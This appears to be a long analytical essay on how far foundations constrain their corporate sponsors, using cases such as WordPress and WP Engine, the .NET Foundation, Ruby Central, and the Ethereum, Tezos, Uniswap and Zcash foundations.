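The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether VMware had broken the license. A Hamburg court dismissed it in 2016 on a point of German evidence law, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Hellwig Announces He Will Appeal VMware Ruling* (2016). The appeal court dismissed it again on February 28, 2019. Hellwig (2019) explained that the judges found too little proof that he owned the rights in the code VMware had taken, or that copyright protected it. He decided not to appeal further because VMware had announced it would stop using Linux code in the product.

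The two sides disagree about why VMware removed the component. VMware (2019) said it had been working for years to remove it, "for reasons unrelated to the litigation". The Software Freedom Conservancy's *VMware Suit Concludes in Germany* (2019) calls the removal a reluctant form of compliance and a victory. Either could be right, and neither account gives the Linux Foundation any part in the outcome.

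The foundation could not have brought the suit itself because it does not own the kernel's copyright. It could have pressured VMware, which was a member, but a trade association has little reason to do that, and the foundation had no effect on VMware. The bylaw change shows that a board made up mostly of company representatives could remove the public's seats without asking the people who had paid for a vote. There is no evidence that VMware asked for the change.

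### WordPress: a trademark given away and licensed back

Matt Mullenweg, whose decision to drop React helped change Facebook's mind, also runs Automattic, which sells WordPress hosting. In 2010 Automattic gave the WordPress trademark to the WordPress Foundation, a nonprofit. Mullenweg announced in *A New Home for the WordPress Trademark*, on ma.tt, that the name was "now fully independent from any company". The foundation thanked Automattic for giving up a trademark worth millions and promised to safeguard it.

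Automattic described the result differently after it fell out with a competitor. According to its *WordPress Trademarks* (2024), the foundation owns the right to use the name non-commercially, while Automattic owns the commercial right and can license it to other businesses, or refuse to, at its "sole discretion". So the foundation owned the trademark but could not decide which hosting companies could use it, the question most likely to cause a dispute.

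The foundation was also closely tied to the company. According to Plugin Vulnerabilities (2024), a blog critical of Mullenweg, the foundation's most recent tax filing at the time listed three board members. They were Mullenweg, Chele Chiavacci Farley and Mark Ghosh, who had once sold Mullenweg a blog about WordPress. Minutes quoted by Plugin Vulnerabilities (2024) show that the board met once a year and that an Automattic employee briefed it on the foundation's programs. Mullenweg has said he is only "one of three votes". In *Was the WordPress Foundation Just Matt Mullenweg* (2024), Plugin Vulnerabilities asks who else was on the board when it granted the license. That is a fair question because the license left later directors with so little to decide.

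In September 2024 Mullenweg publicly called WP Engine, a rival hosting company backed by the private equity firm Silver Lake, a "cancer" on WordPress. According to TechSpot, Automattic wanted WP Engine to pay 8 percent of its monthly revenue for a trademark license. WP Engine replied that it could fairly use the WordPress name to describe the software it hosts.

WP Engine has published a timeline of what followed. On September 25, WordPress.org, the site that distributes updates and add-ons, blocked the company, so WP Engine's customers had to update their sites by hand. WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg on October 2. On October 12, WordPress.org took over the listing for Advanced Custom Fields, one of WP Engine's most popular add-ons. On December 10, a federal judge ordered the defendants to restore WP Engine's access.

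The foundation had little power over WordPress.org. Mullenweg personally owns the site, according to PPC Land, and he also controls 84 percent of the votes in Automattic. But the foundation licenses the WordPress name to the site and, depending on the terms, could have threatened to withdraw the license unless the site treated all hosting companies alike. There is no public sign that it considered this.

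The WordPress Foundation helped Automattic in its dispute with WP Engine. It changed its trademark policy to criticize WP Engine by name, saying that people mistook the company for an official WordPress business. In October 2025 it joined Automattic, Mullenweg and WooCommerce, Automattic's online-shop business, in countersuing WP Engine. Law360's *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al* describes the counterclaims as trademark claims accusing WP Engine of sowing confusion, and WP Engine's *Motion to Dismiss Counterclaims* (2025) lists the foundation among the claimants.

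The foundation may have had an innocent reason to join the case. A trademark's owner has a duty to protect it from confusing uses, and courts often expect the owner to take part when a licensee sues. If WP Engine misled customers, an independent foundation might also have joined, but it would probably have asked whether its licensee should be cutting off a competitor's customers. The foundation's support for Automattic is documented, but Mullenweg's roles in both organizations make it hard to call that support an independent judgment.

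The lawsuit is still going on. In September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed some of WP Engine's claims and let others proceed. Mullenweg wrote on ma.tt (2025) that the court had dismissed the antitrust, monopolization and extortion claims. WP Engine said that most of its claims had survived, and Bloomberg Law's *WordPress Must Face Defamation, Fraud Claims in Trademark Suit* (2025) confirms that these included defamation and fraud.

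WP Engine then rewrote its antitrust case. According to TechRadar's *WP Engine-Automattic feud resurfaces with new claims of royalty fees*, the company alleged that another hosting business, Newfold Digital, already paid Automattic for the trademark, and that Mullenweg had pressed the payment company Stripe to drop WP Engine. Automattic answered that there was "nothing new here". On September 24, 2026, the court let the antitrust claims proceed, although Automattic "scored seven wins" in the same ruling, according to Montti's *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims* (2026). The ruling allows WP Engine to try to prove its allegations but does not establish that they are true.

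The two sides are also fighting over whether evidence was destroyed. In April 2026 a magistrate judge found it plausible that Mullenweg had deleted relevant messages, or let them disappear, after he was obliged to keep them. WP Engine asked for sanctions in July. According to *Judge Says He’s Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine’s Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026), by October 11 the judge was leaning toward refusing because he did not see enough to find that anyone had destroyed evidence.

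Automattic's directors have gone further against Mullenweg than the foundation ever has. In September 2026 they put him on paid leave, according to 404 Media's *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'*, and he accused board members of "conspiring" behind his back. By September 13 the company had confirmed that he was back in charge, though Montti (2026), in *Matt Mullenweg Apparently Back In Charge At Automattic*, noted that it was unclear what had happened. No public information connects the foundation with either decision.

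The foundation had no effect on Automattic's plan. A court made Automattic restore access for WP Engine, a competitor that had requested the order. The WordPress Foundation fails Zaitsev's two conditions, but he thinks Mullenweg, as WordPress's creator, is entitled to run the project as he likes. He objects that a foundation with so little control may lead people to trust the project more than they would if Mullenweg openly claimed the final say.

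In the earlier model, a sponsor signals good faith by giving up a valuable name. But Automattic gave up much less than it seemed to, because it kept the commercial rights. The gift may still have reassured volunteers, since few of them would have read the license.

### The .NET Foundation: an elected board and a Microsoft director

Microsoft created the .NET Foundation in 2014 to support open-source work on .NET, its system for building and running programs. By 2021, members elected six of the foundation's seven directors and Microsoft appointed one, but the executive director, Claire Novotny, worked for Microsoft.

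That autumn an elected director, Rodney Littles, resigned and asked publicly whether the foundation existed to help the community or to enforce Microsoft's will. Novotny then apologized for merging her own change into a member project without its maintainers' agreement. Other maintainers complained that the foundation had moved their projects into a GitHub account that gave it administrative control over them. Novotny stepped down as executive director in October, and the foundation apologized and promised to repair its relations with the projects.

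These complaints show that the foundation used its powers on volunteers, but not that Microsoft directed it to. Novotny had contributed to some of the projects herself, and overeager administration would explain most of what happened. Still, volunteers could not easily tell whether a Microsoft employee with control of their code was acting for the foundation or for her employer.

A dispute the same month is a better test, because it concerned Microsoft's own plan. Hot Reload lets programmers change a program while it is running. Microsoft decided to remove it from the free command-line tools for .NET and offer it only through Visual Studio, its own programming application. The code was open source and belonged to a .NET Foundation project, and developers accused Microsoft of taking back something it had given away.

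Microsoft admitted a mistake and reversed the decision within days, apparently because developers, including some inside the company, were angry. The foundation had no effect on the outcome. It did not use any power against the plan and probably had none, since Microsoft employed the people who decided what went into the official release, much as Meta did with PyTorch.

Elected directors made little difference here because they were volunteers with other jobs, and Microsoft's staff did the daily work. Their board majority was of little use for decisions they learned about only when everybody else did.

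### Ruby Central: a deadline attached to the money

Ruby Central, an American charity, runs conferences for users of the programming language Ruby and operates RubyGems.org, where programmers download Ruby packages. Volunteers and paid contractors had long maintained the related tools, RubyGems and Bundler, in a shared GitHub account.

In September 2025 Ruby Central took control of that account and removed its long-standing maintainers. One of them, Ellen Dash, resigned and publicly called it a hostile takeover. Ruby Central said it had to protect the service against software supply-chain attacks, in which somebody slips malicious code into a package that many companies use. It wanted to limit administrative access to people who worked for it under signed agreements.

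The Ruby developer Joel Drapper reported a different motive. He wrote that Shopify, an e-commerce company and major funder of Ruby Central, had demanded the takeover and threatened to withdraw its money. According to Drapper, Ruby Central was in a weak position because Sidekiq, a Ruby software company, had ended its funding of $250,000 a year to protest a conference speaker.

Freedom Dumlao, a Ruby Central director, supported part of this account, writing that the board had faced a deadline to tighten access or lose funding that kept the service running. This is unusually direct evidence of a funder's influence, since directors seldom admit such a thing in public. It does not establish that Shopify wrote the demand or chose which maintainers should go. The public evidence for those claims is Drapper's reporting, which relied largely on unnamed sources.

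The funder's request may also have been reasonable, since many companies depend on RubyGems.org and loosely controlled administrator accounts are a real danger. Ruby Central could have agreed with the aim and still negotiated new terms with the maintainers before removing them. The deadline seems to have mainly affected how abruptly Ruby Central acted.

In October 2025 Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the language's core team would take over the RubyGems and Bundler repositories, while Ruby Central kept running the download service. Some of the former maintainers started a rival service. So the charity lost sole control of the code within about a month, because of the community's reaction rather than any refusal of its own. If a funder did demand that Ruby Central take control of the code, the charity had *no effect* on the demand. Nobody has published such a demand, so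 this grade is less certain than the others.

### Means and will

Ruby Central fits the earlier prediction about income, since losing one large donor left it less able to refuse another. The Linux Foundation fits less neatly, because it had more than 500 corporate members in 2016 and could easily have survived without VMware's dues.

The NATS dispute suggests why having many funders was not enough. Synadia wanted something the other CNCF members had no reason to give it, so the Linux Foundation's lawyers could act against one member on behalf of the rest. But many companies ship products containing Linux, and any of them might face a lawsuit like Hellwig's. Members who would stop a rival from seizing a trademark may still agree that they do not want a license enforcer on the board. Having several funders protects a foundation from a company that stands alone, but probably does little when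 the funders all want the same thing.

The WordPress Foundation had given away the commercial rights in its main asset, its board included the head of its sponsor, and it relied on the sponsor's staff. Even a determined director would have had little to withhold from the sponsor. The Linux Foundation had money and formal power over its members, so it could have acted but chose not to. Better legal drafting in 2010 might have helped the WordPress Foundation, but it would not have given the Linux Foundation's directors a reason to confront one of their own members.

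## Ethereum, Tezos and Uniswap: crypto foundations beside a development company

Ruby Central needed its donors and the WordPress Foundation relied on its sponsor's staff, but crypto foundations often start out richer than the companies they work with. This is because crypto projects raise money by selling the public tokens, which are digital units that buyers can later spend on the network or trade. A foundation that keeps the proceeds should find it easier to refuse a company, since the company cannot threaten to cut off its funding.

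### Why crypto projects pair a foundation with a company

Founders who sell tokens collect bitcoin or ether from thousands of strangers, usually before the network exists. If they put that money into their own company, it would belong to the shareholders, and the sale could look like a sale of shares. A Swiss foundation has no shareholders, its charter ties its assets to a stated purpose, and a government authority supervises it. Founders could also describe the buyers' payments as donations, but this did not settle the legal question. After the Tezos project raised money through a foundation in 2017, *Is Tezos in Trouble?* (Roberts, 2017) reported that it remained unclear whether buyers had donated to a software project or had in effect bought early shares.

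A foundation is also useful after launch. Many projects let token holders vote on software changes and on a shared treasury, but token holders cannot sign a contract or appear in court as a group. According to Blockworks' *Did crypto just have its LLC moment?*, these groups have mostly incorporated in the Cayman Islands, become Swiss foundations or gone without a legal form.

From 2018, US securities law gave founders another reason to divide the work between a company and a foundation, or at least to appear to. Under the Supreme Court's 1946 Howey decision, a deal is a security when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A token fits that description if its price depends on what the founders' company does next. In June 2018 William Hinman, a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in a speech that sales of ether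 were not securities transactions, because the Ethereum network had become decentralized. Jennings's complaint about costly "independent" foundations starts from this incentive.

A foundation could benefit under securities law from looking independent, even if it never refused the company anything. A regulator can check whether two organizations have separate boards and bank accounts, but would find it much harder to notice that one always agrees with the other. Securities law cannot explain every pairing, though, because Ethereum's founders chose a foundation four years before Hinman's speech.

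### Ethereum's founders drop their company

The founders of Ethereum first planned to run it as a business. In February 2014 Mihai Alisie, one of eight co-founders, and Herbert Sterchi registered a for-profit company, EthSuisse, in the Swiss town of Zug. According to Early Days of Ethereum's *Red Wedding*, the founders met there on June 7 because the law required them to meet in person before the other seven could become officers. They fought and dissolved their leadership group, and Vitalik Buterin, who had conceived Ethereum, asked five of the others to return. Charles Hoskinson and Amir Chetrit had to leave but kept their allocations of ether.

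Hoskinson had wanted Ethereum to be a business. TIME's article on Laura Shin's book about the period says that two businessmen were removed and describes the outcome as a victory for the developers. Alisie (2015), in *Mihai’s Ethereum Project Update. The First Year*, gives a milder account. He recalls "intense soul-searching sessions" that June over whether to be for-profit, and says the founders chose to be a nonprofit to keep their vision from being corrupted.

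Buterin, Alisie and Taylor Gerring set up the Ethereum Foundation on July 14, 2014. The token sale began ten days later, ran for 42 days and brought in more than 31,500 bitcoin, then worth about $18 million. Buyers received ether but no say in the foundation.

Ethereum's founders gave up a commercial plan before the foundation existed, so this was not a case of a foundation constraining its sponsor. The people who opposed a business prevailed before there was any money at stake. Ethereum's start was very different from those of Eclipse or PyTorch because no later owner had to be persuaded to hand anything over.

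### Independence from companies, and a very small board

The foundation tried to separate itself from its founders' interests. In February 2015 its leaders agreed to replace themselves with accomplished professionals with "minimal conflicts of interest", according to the Ethereum Foundation (2015). Three such directors took over in August. Early Days of Ethereum's *Stiftung Ethereum* reports that all three resigned on December 17 and that Buterin was the only director for the next seven months. It suggests that the foundation may have broken Swiss law in that time, because no director lived in Switzerland.

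The Ethereum Foundation's board had three members, one of them Buterin, from late 2016 until early 2025. When critics demanded new management in January 2025, he replied on social media that "the person deciding the new EF leadership team is me". He added that he wanted to give the foundation a proper board.

Nobody, including any company, could replace these directors the way a Platinum member of the Linux Foundation can replace the director it appoints. The Ethereum Foundation has no members, and people who own ether do not elect its board. This protects it from a commercial takeover, but also makes its independence depend largely on one person's judgment.

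### ConsenSys and the direction of the money

Joseph Lubin, one of the five founders whom Buterin asked to return, later founded ConsenSys, the best-known company building on Ethereum. ConsenSys makes MetaMask, a wallet for holding and spending tokens, and Infura, which lets applications use the network without running their own computers. Lubin was also an official adviser to the foundation in early 2015. These ties could make ConsenSys look like the foundation's sponsor.

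The Ethereum Foundation never lived on ConsenSys's money, so ConsenSys could not pressure it by withdrawing a donation. The foundation reported about $970 million in assets at the end of October 2024, most of it in ether, and it has paid for other people's work. In 2021 it began a program that set aside ether for the teams writing Ethereum's main programs, including the one at ConsenSys, and let them keep the earnings.

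The foundation also has little hold on ConsenSys. In 2023 the company launched Linea, its own network on top of Ethereum. It needed no permission because Ethereum's code is open and anyone may build on it. The foundation can refuse funding, and its researchers strongly influence changes to the core software. But several independent teams write that software, and the people who run it decide whether to install new versions, so the foundation could not impose a change that ConsenSys opposed or block one that everybody else wanted.

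Ethereum shows how a foundation can escape dependence on a sponsor, but it offers little evidence of how a foundation restrains one. The foundation's finances are still vulnerable to changes in the value of ether. In June 2026 it parted with 54 people, roughly a fifth of its staff. In Ethereum Foundation's *The EF’s new structure* (2026), its management wrote that it needed to work "without excessive disruption from short-term market movements". They also promised to keep clear of "corpo-compromised crypto", and said that the team working on the core software does not exist to make Ethereum more marketable. No company has publicly tested these statements of intent.

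### Researchers with a second paymaster

Companies that cannot threaten a foundation's budget may still be able to pay its staff. In May 2024 Justin Drake and Dankrad Feist, two of the Ethereum Foundation's leading researchers, disclosed that they had become advisers to EigenLayer in return for its tokens. Drake said his tokens could be worth more than everything else he owned.

People who stake on Ethereum deposit ether and lose some of it if they cheat. EigenLayer lets them pledge the same ether a second time to secure other services. Critics worried that a failure in one of those services might spread back to Ethereum. If Ethereum's developers ever had to decide whether to limit the practice, two of the most influential people in the discussion would have had a large financial interest in the outcome. Drake said that he had joined in a personal capacity and would concentrate on the risks,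 which is plausible, since a project that could endanger Ethereum benefits from advisers who understand the danger.

Aya Miyaguchi, then the foundation's executive director, responded that culture and individual judgment had not been enough and that a formal policy was coming. The foundation had adopted a conflict-of-interest policy by that autumn. In November Drake gave up the advisory role, apologized, and said he would turn down all advisory positions and private investments in crypto companies, which went further than the policy required.

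The policy constrained the foundation's employees but had no visible effect on EigenLayer's plans. The company lost a prestigious adviser and carried on with its product. A rule like this is still worth having, because researchers who hold a company's tokens have a financial reason to approve what it wants, and the foundation's accounts don't show this. The rule stops constraining people when they leave the foundation. Feist moved in October 2025 to Tempo, a payments blockchain that the payment company Stripe supports.

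### Tezos: the money in Zug and the code with the founders

The Tezos Foundation held the project's money while a separate company held its software, and the two were in dispute within months. Arthur and Kathleen Breitman, a married couple, designed Tezos to compete with Ethereum and controlled Dynamic Ledger Solutions (DLS), the company that wrote the code. In July 2017 a 13-day token sale raised $232 million in bitcoin and ether, a record at the time, and the foundation, based in Zug, took charge of the money. Johann Gevers was the foundation's president and one of its three directors.

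According to Roberts, the foundation was supposed to buy DLS from the Breitmans and then spend most of the money on building and promoting the network. This created tension from the start, because the founders would be selling their company to a foundation they had helped set up, and any director who took the foundation's independence seriously would have had to consider whether the deal was a good one.

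The dispute became public in October 2017, when the Breitmans asked Gevers to resign. Kathleen Breitman told Fortune that he had missed deadlines, avoided board meetings, and failed to hire staff or pay people he had promised to pay. She also said he had tried to get a $1.5 million bonus while telling the other directors it was worth $300,000. Gevers accused the couple of trying "to bypass the Swiss legal structure and take over control of the foundation", and blamed them for months of delay.

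Guido Schmitz-Krummacher, another director, told Swissinfo that the board had ignored the Breitmans' demand to suspend Gevers because Swiss law presumes innocence and a claim needs evidence. Kathleen Breitman had said that the foundation did suspend Gevers from his operational role. These accounts can both be true if he lost some daily duties but kept his board seat. The board ordered an outside audit, but Gevers was to help judge its findings. According to Swissinfo's *Gevers to play key role in settling Tezos dispute*, the dispute had delayed the project by at least two months by then, and buyers had filed three class actions in the United States.

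Swiss supervision did not resolve the matter. The authority that oversees foundations can revoke a board's decisions and, in extreme cases, remove directors. Dominique Jakob, a law professor in Zurich, told Swissinfo that it seldom does so and first leaves directors to resolve their own conflicts. The buyers had no vote. The foundation's assets had grown to about $500 million as cryptocurrency prices rose, so it could have outlasted almost any opponent.

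### A rival foundation ends the stalemate

In early February 2018 a group of Tezos supporters announced a second Swiss foundation, T2. Its founder, Ryan Jesperson, had invested in the token sale and started a petition against Gevers. Its board included Olaf Carlson-Wee, head of the crypto fund Polychain, whom the Tezos Foundation had turned down as a member. Carlson-Wee complained that the Tezos Foundation was not spending money on the community and had not explained why.

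T2 wanted Tezos to go ahead as planned if possible, but it also published a way to proceed without the original foundation. DLS would release the software with the same starting list of token owners, so everyone who had paid in the sale would receive their tokens. T2 would get the reserve, the tenth of all tokens that the Tezos Foundation had expected to receive over four years. CoinDesk's *Tezos Has a New Board, But What About the Money?* called this a "nuclear option" and noted that DLS would have to agree and that its contract with the foundation would have to allow it.

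The plan would have left the foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars and no network to spend them on. In terms of the earlier model, the company could have left and kept nearly all its users, who wanted their tokens and did not much care which foundation endorsed them. But leaving would have been expensive for the Breitmans, who would have given up the foundation's money and probably the sale of their company as well.

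On February 18 Kathleen Breitman told an audience at UCLA that the company was "going rogue" and would release the tokens within weeks. Gevers resigned four days later. The foundation described the resignation as voluntary, and Gevers called it a good resolution for the project. Jesperson replaced him as president, and Michel Mauny, who had also been on T2's board, replaced another director, Diego Olivier Fernandez Pons. Wieczner (2018) reported in *Tezos Finally Plans to Launch ICO Coin After Ousting Swiss Foundation Head* that the price of the unreleased tokens rose by more than 10 percent that day.

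The Tezos network launched in test form at the end of June 2018 and fully in September. The class actions ended in a $25 million settlement in 2020.

### How to grade Tezos

The foundation *delayed* the Breitmans but did not change their direction. They wanted to launch Tezos with the foundation's money and without Gevers, and they eventually did. Even this grade may be too high, because a constraint requires the foundation to have used a power, and the two sides disagree about whether it did. Gevers may have held back the money to defend the foundation's independence against a takeover. But if the Breitmans' account is accurate, he did not do his job, and a foundation that fails to hire people or hold meetings slows its sponsor without refusing it anything. The most useful fact for settling this would be how much money the foundation had passed to DLS, which CoinDesk could not establish.

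The length of the delay is also uncertain. In October 2017 Kathleen Breitman still expected to distribute the tokens by February. The launch came four months after February, and Gevers was gone throughout that time, so ordinary engineering problems must account for some of the delay.

Gevers thought the Breitmans wanted control of the foundation, and his supporters could argue that they got more than a launch, since the new board was drawn from people who had campaigned on their side. But Jesperson and Carlson-Wee had put their own money into the project, and the investors had their own reasons to be angry with a board that would not act. A foundation that loses the confidence of the people whose money it holds is in a weak position, whatever its charter allows. The sponsor did not need the power to dismiss Gevers because enough other people wanted him gone.

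### Uniswap: the foundation moves into the company

Uniswap is software on Ethereum for trading tokens without a broker. People who supply tokens for trading, called liquidity providers, earn a fee on each trade. The company Uniswap Labs wrote every version. In September 2020 it issued UNI, a token whose holders vote on the project's rules and its large treasury. Only a vote of UNI holders could turn on the "fee switch", which diverts part of the trading fees from liquidity providers. The company chose a license for version 3 that restricted commercial use for up to two years. Other Internet's *Effective Accountability for Uniswap Governance* explains that token holders took over management of that license.

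Devin Walsh and Ken Ng proposed the Uniswap Foundation in August 2022, to be funded from the token holders' treasury, which Uniswap Labs did not control. The foundation gave grants and helped token holders organize votes, but there is little sign that it used its financial independence against Labs. DL News reported that some token holders were angry when Labs launched its own blockchain, Unichain, without consulting them. The foundation then helped Unichain grow, and *UNIfication* (Walsh and Ng, 2025) lists this support among the foundation's achievements.

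Representative Sean Casten suggested in June 2025 that the Uniswap Foundation had too much power over token holders. A year earlier, the foundation had postponed a vote on the fee switch because an unnamed stakeholder had raised a new issue. Outsiders could not tell whether the delay protected token holders or someone else.

On November 10, 2025, Labs and the foundation jointly proposed to merge their work (Adams, Ng and Walsh, 2025, *UNIfication Proposal*). Most of the foundation's employees would move to the company. A small team would stay to hand out the remaining grants budget of about $100 million, after which the foundation would close. Hayden Adams, who founded Uniswap and runs Labs, would join the foundation's three directors, along with his Labs colleague Callil Capuozzo. The proposal also called for turning on the fee switch, using the proceeds to destroy UNI tokens and so make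 the remaining ones scarcer, and immediately destroying 100 million UNI from the treasury.

Walsh and Ng cited the changed regulatory climate as one reason for the timing. They created the foundation while the SEC was pursuing crypto companies and proposed to wind it down after the SEC changed course. This sequence suggests that legal risk was one reason the two organizations stayed separate.

### What the company agreed to

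Earlier in 2025, the token holders had adopted a new legal form under Wyoming law, called DUNI, which allows them to sign contracts as a group and enforce votes in court. The Uniswap Foundation is DUNI's agent, and its *DUNI Ministerial Agent Agreement* gives it a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that a trustee owes, when it handles DUNI's funds. Labs signed a services agreement with DUNI, which The Block's *'Vote before Christmas or end up on Santa's naughty list'* (2025) describes as legally binding in Wyoming.

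Labs agreed to stop charging fees on its website, wallet and programming interface, and not to pursue strategies that conflict with token holders' interests. In return, the treasury would pay it 20 million UNI a year for two years, in quarterly installments. That was worth about $118 million a year at the price on the day voting closed.

The installments are probably the most useful limit. Adams and colleagues specify that the tokens stay in the treasury until each installment falls due, and that a vote can cancel whatever Labs has not yet received. Token holders could therefore stop paying the company without going to court. However, an outside review posted under the *UNIfication Proposal* pointed out that Labs could collect its first 5 million UNI on January 1, 2026, a week after the vote. The promise to avoid conflicting strategies is much vaguer, and a judge would have to determine the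 interests of thousands of anonymous token holders.

Most of the foundation's employees were about to work for Labs, so they were poorly placed to bargain with it. The foundation appointed a committee, Ben Jones and Hart Lambur, to negotiate for the token holders, and the committee had its own law firm. The final agreement differed from the draft that Labs and the foundation had published, which suggests that the committee did some negotiating. But Lambur was one of the foundation's three directors, and the foundation had already endorsed the merger.

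The vote closed on December 25. AMBCrypto reported 125,342,017 tokens in favor and 742 against, with a quorum of 40 million. The vote was so lopsided partly because holders expected the price of UNI to rise. They also had to vote on a single package, so they could not approve the destruction of tokens, which they had wanted for years, without approving the transfer of the foundation's staff. One participant on the forum wrote that the proposal read more like "here's what's happening" than an invitation to talk. Another asked whether the foundation would return money that token holders had already approved for development and growth. A third doubted that Labs could serve both its venture investors and token holders, since it would have to sell its UNI to make money from it.

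The Uniswap Foundation did not constrain Labs here. It proposed the plan together with Labs, and there is no record of it refusing anything the company wanted. Labs did accept new limits, but it wrote the proposal itself and was well paid for accepting them. The arrangement is close to the contracts that Jennings recommends in place of foundations, so whether it constrains Labs depends on whether token holders use their new powers. They still have some power over Labs, which had to ask for their approval in November 2026 to replace a faulty component that had left fees stuck on another blockchain (EconoTimes, *Uniswap Snapshot Vote Targets X Layer Route After a Stalled Fee Burn*, 2026). Nobody had a reason to oppose that repair, and Labs has not yet had to ask for something that token holders would rather refuse.

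### Money, code and votes

| | Who held the money | Who held the code | Who had the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | The foundation, from its own token sale | Nobody exclusively. Several teams write it under open licenses. | A small board, for the foundation. People who run the software choose its version. |
| Tezos, 2017–18 | The foundation | The founders' company | The foundation's three directors |
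| Uniswap, 2025 | Token holders, through the treasury | Labs writes it. Token holders control the fees. | Token holders |

The Ethereum Foundation funded a range of developers, so no company became indispensable. If it had fallen into a dispute with ConsenSys, plenty of other people could have done the work. The Tezos Foundation had far more money than the Ethereum Foundation had raised, but only one team could launch its network. The foundation and that team could each block the other, but neither could finish the project alone.

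The Breitmans' position was stronger than the split suggests, because thousands of people had paid for tokens they did not yet have and only the company could deliver them soon. As the stalemate went on, more of these buyers turned against the board. When a foundation refuses a sponsor after the software is running, as the CNCF did with NATS, users already have what they want and may resent the company for threatening it.

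At Uniswap, token holders controlled the treasury and the fee switch, and Labs employed the programmers. The foundation could advise and award grants, but if it had opposed the merger, Labs could still have taken the proposal to token holders. With the foundation's closure, scattered token holders lose an organization whose paid staff read proposals, and they will probably miss it the next time they disagree with Labs.

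Tezos might have gone differently if the foundation had spent its money earlier. It had several hundred million dollars and could have hired a second team to work on the software, if DLS's rights in the code allowed that. The threat to launch without the foundation would then have been weaker.

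## Zcash: a shared veto over the name, and a nonprofit owner that refused a sale

The Electric Coin Company (ECC) created Zcash, a cryptocurrency that lets users hide the details of their payments, and launched it in 2016. Two nonprofits have held power over the company. The Zcash Foundation has owned the Zcash name since 2019, and a charity called Bootstrap became ECC's owner in 2020. Both nonprofits publicly refused ECC something, which the Uniswap Foundation never did with Uniswap Labs.

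The Zcash Foundation did not depend on ECC for money. The Zcash network issues new coins to reward "miners", whose computers process the payments, and for years it set part of each reward aside for development. Electric Coin Co.'s *March 2024 Transparency Report* (2024) lists 7 percent of the reward for Bootstrap and 5 percent for the foundation, or about $214,000 and $153,000 a month at the price ECC used. ECC also reported that the foundation shared no directors, officers or staff with Bootstrap or ECC. ECC could not cut off the foundation's income, but the wider Zcash community could, because the arrangement expired after a few years and needed fresh agreement to continue.

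### A promise to share the name

At first ECC owned the Zcash trademark alone. In July 2018 a community panel that the foundation had set up voted 48 to 15 to move the trademark to the foundation, according to The Cryptonomist. The foundation could not enforce the vote, but ECC agreed to negotiate. The two sides outlined a "2-of-2" deal, a term from digital wallets that need two keys to spend funds, which would have let either organization block a use of the name that it opposed.

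In August 2019 Electric Coin Co. (ECC) backed away from the double veto. Its chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, wrote in the company's *Note about trademark strategy* that the arrangement was prone to deadlock, and that two organizations that disagreed might never manage to bring in a third. He preferred to wait until the community had designed a broader system of control. Until then ECC would keep the trademark, and he promised to use it to honor the community's decisions.

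This looked worse because the scheme that had paid for Zcash's development was about to end, and the community was debating whether the next network upgrade should include a new fund for ECC. Matthew Green, a member of the foundation's board, wrote that sole control gave the company a "legal hammer" in that debate. Josh Cincinnati, the foundation's executive director, warned that he might advise his board to stay out of any later trademark deal. Even an ECC employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tendency to deadlock was useful, since a change the two organizations could not agree on should not go ahead.

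By September 3, the foundation had postponed all its decisions about the upgrade, according to The Block's *Zcash Foundation express concerns over delayed trademark transfer* (2019). This put pressure on ECC, which could not easily win a new fund without the foundation's cooperation because the foundation ran the panel whose votes were the main evidence of what the community wanted.

In Electric Coin Co.'s *Update on trademark strategy*, Wilcox apologized for the confusion and said the foundation had suggested using its veto to set conditions on what the community could decide. He wanted both organizations to promise never to override the community's panel, and to admit a third party within a reasonable time.

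On November 6, 2019, ECC gave the trademark to the foundation under a contract that preserved each side's veto over the name. About three months earlier, ECC had said it meant to hold the name alone until a broader system existed. The foundation prepared to restart the consultation on the upgrade.

I grade this as *reshaped*. ECC got a clause about respecting the community's wishes and a veto of its own, but not the third party. Besides the foundation's boycott, ECC faced angry users and dissent among its own staff while it was asking for money. But the boycott delayed the decision ECC most needed, which public anger alone could not have done.

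### How the double veto worked

Some participants in the 2019 debate took "2-of-2" to mean that both organizations had to agree to anything done with the name, including enforcing the trademark against an outsider. Wilcox pointed out that trademark law offered two simpler rules, one letting either organization approve a use of the name on its own and the other letting either forbid it.

The difference matters when the network changes its rules. Everyone who runs Zcash software has to switch to the new version at the same moment, and if some refuse, the network splits into two networks, each with its own coin. Suppose ECC wanted an upgrade and the foundation opposed it. If either organization could approve use of the name on its own, both networks could call themselves Zcash, and buyers would struggle to tell them apart. If each could veto the other's choice, neither network could use the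 name.

The contract followed the second rule. According to Electric Coin Co.'s summary (2019), both parties had to agree on any upgrade that would carry the name. If they could not settle a disagreement before the upgrade took effect, the old and new networks would both lose the name, the logo and the ticker symbol. Each side could still promote its preferred version, but only under another brand.

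A veto therefore hurt whoever used it almost as much as the other side. An organization that blocked an upgrade would destroy a name it had spent years building, so the veto was useful mainly as a threat. Leaving was also damaging, because a party that ended the agreement gave its trademark rights to the other. In the terms of the earlier model, the contract let a departing company take only a small share with it, at least as far as the name was concerned.

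Neither side was allowed to act against the "Clear Consensus" of the community. But the contract defined this as what the evidence showed, and both parties had to agree on that evidence. If they disagreed, they had to go through the contract's dispute procedure. The clause could make it embarrassing for an organization to ignore an obvious majority, but it could not help much when opinion was divided and the two were most likely to disagree.

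### A veto without a public use

There is no public record of either organization formally vetoing an upgrade. The best evidence that the veto mattered in private is *The State of Zcash Governance* (Swihart, 2023). Josh Swihart was a senior ECC executive who was about to leave, and he wanted to abolish the agreement. He wrote that two people, Wilcox at ECC and Jack Gavigan at the foundation, effectively decided what counted as consensus, and that either could refuse a new feature by concluding that the community did not clearly want it.

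Swihart gave one example of behind-the-scenes bargaining, over ZIP 1014, the funding plan that followed the 2019 dispute. He said the two organizations had negotiated privately and decided to leave the committee that awards community grants under the foundation's management instead of making it independent. He was well placed to know this, but he did not say that anyone had threatened a veto over it.

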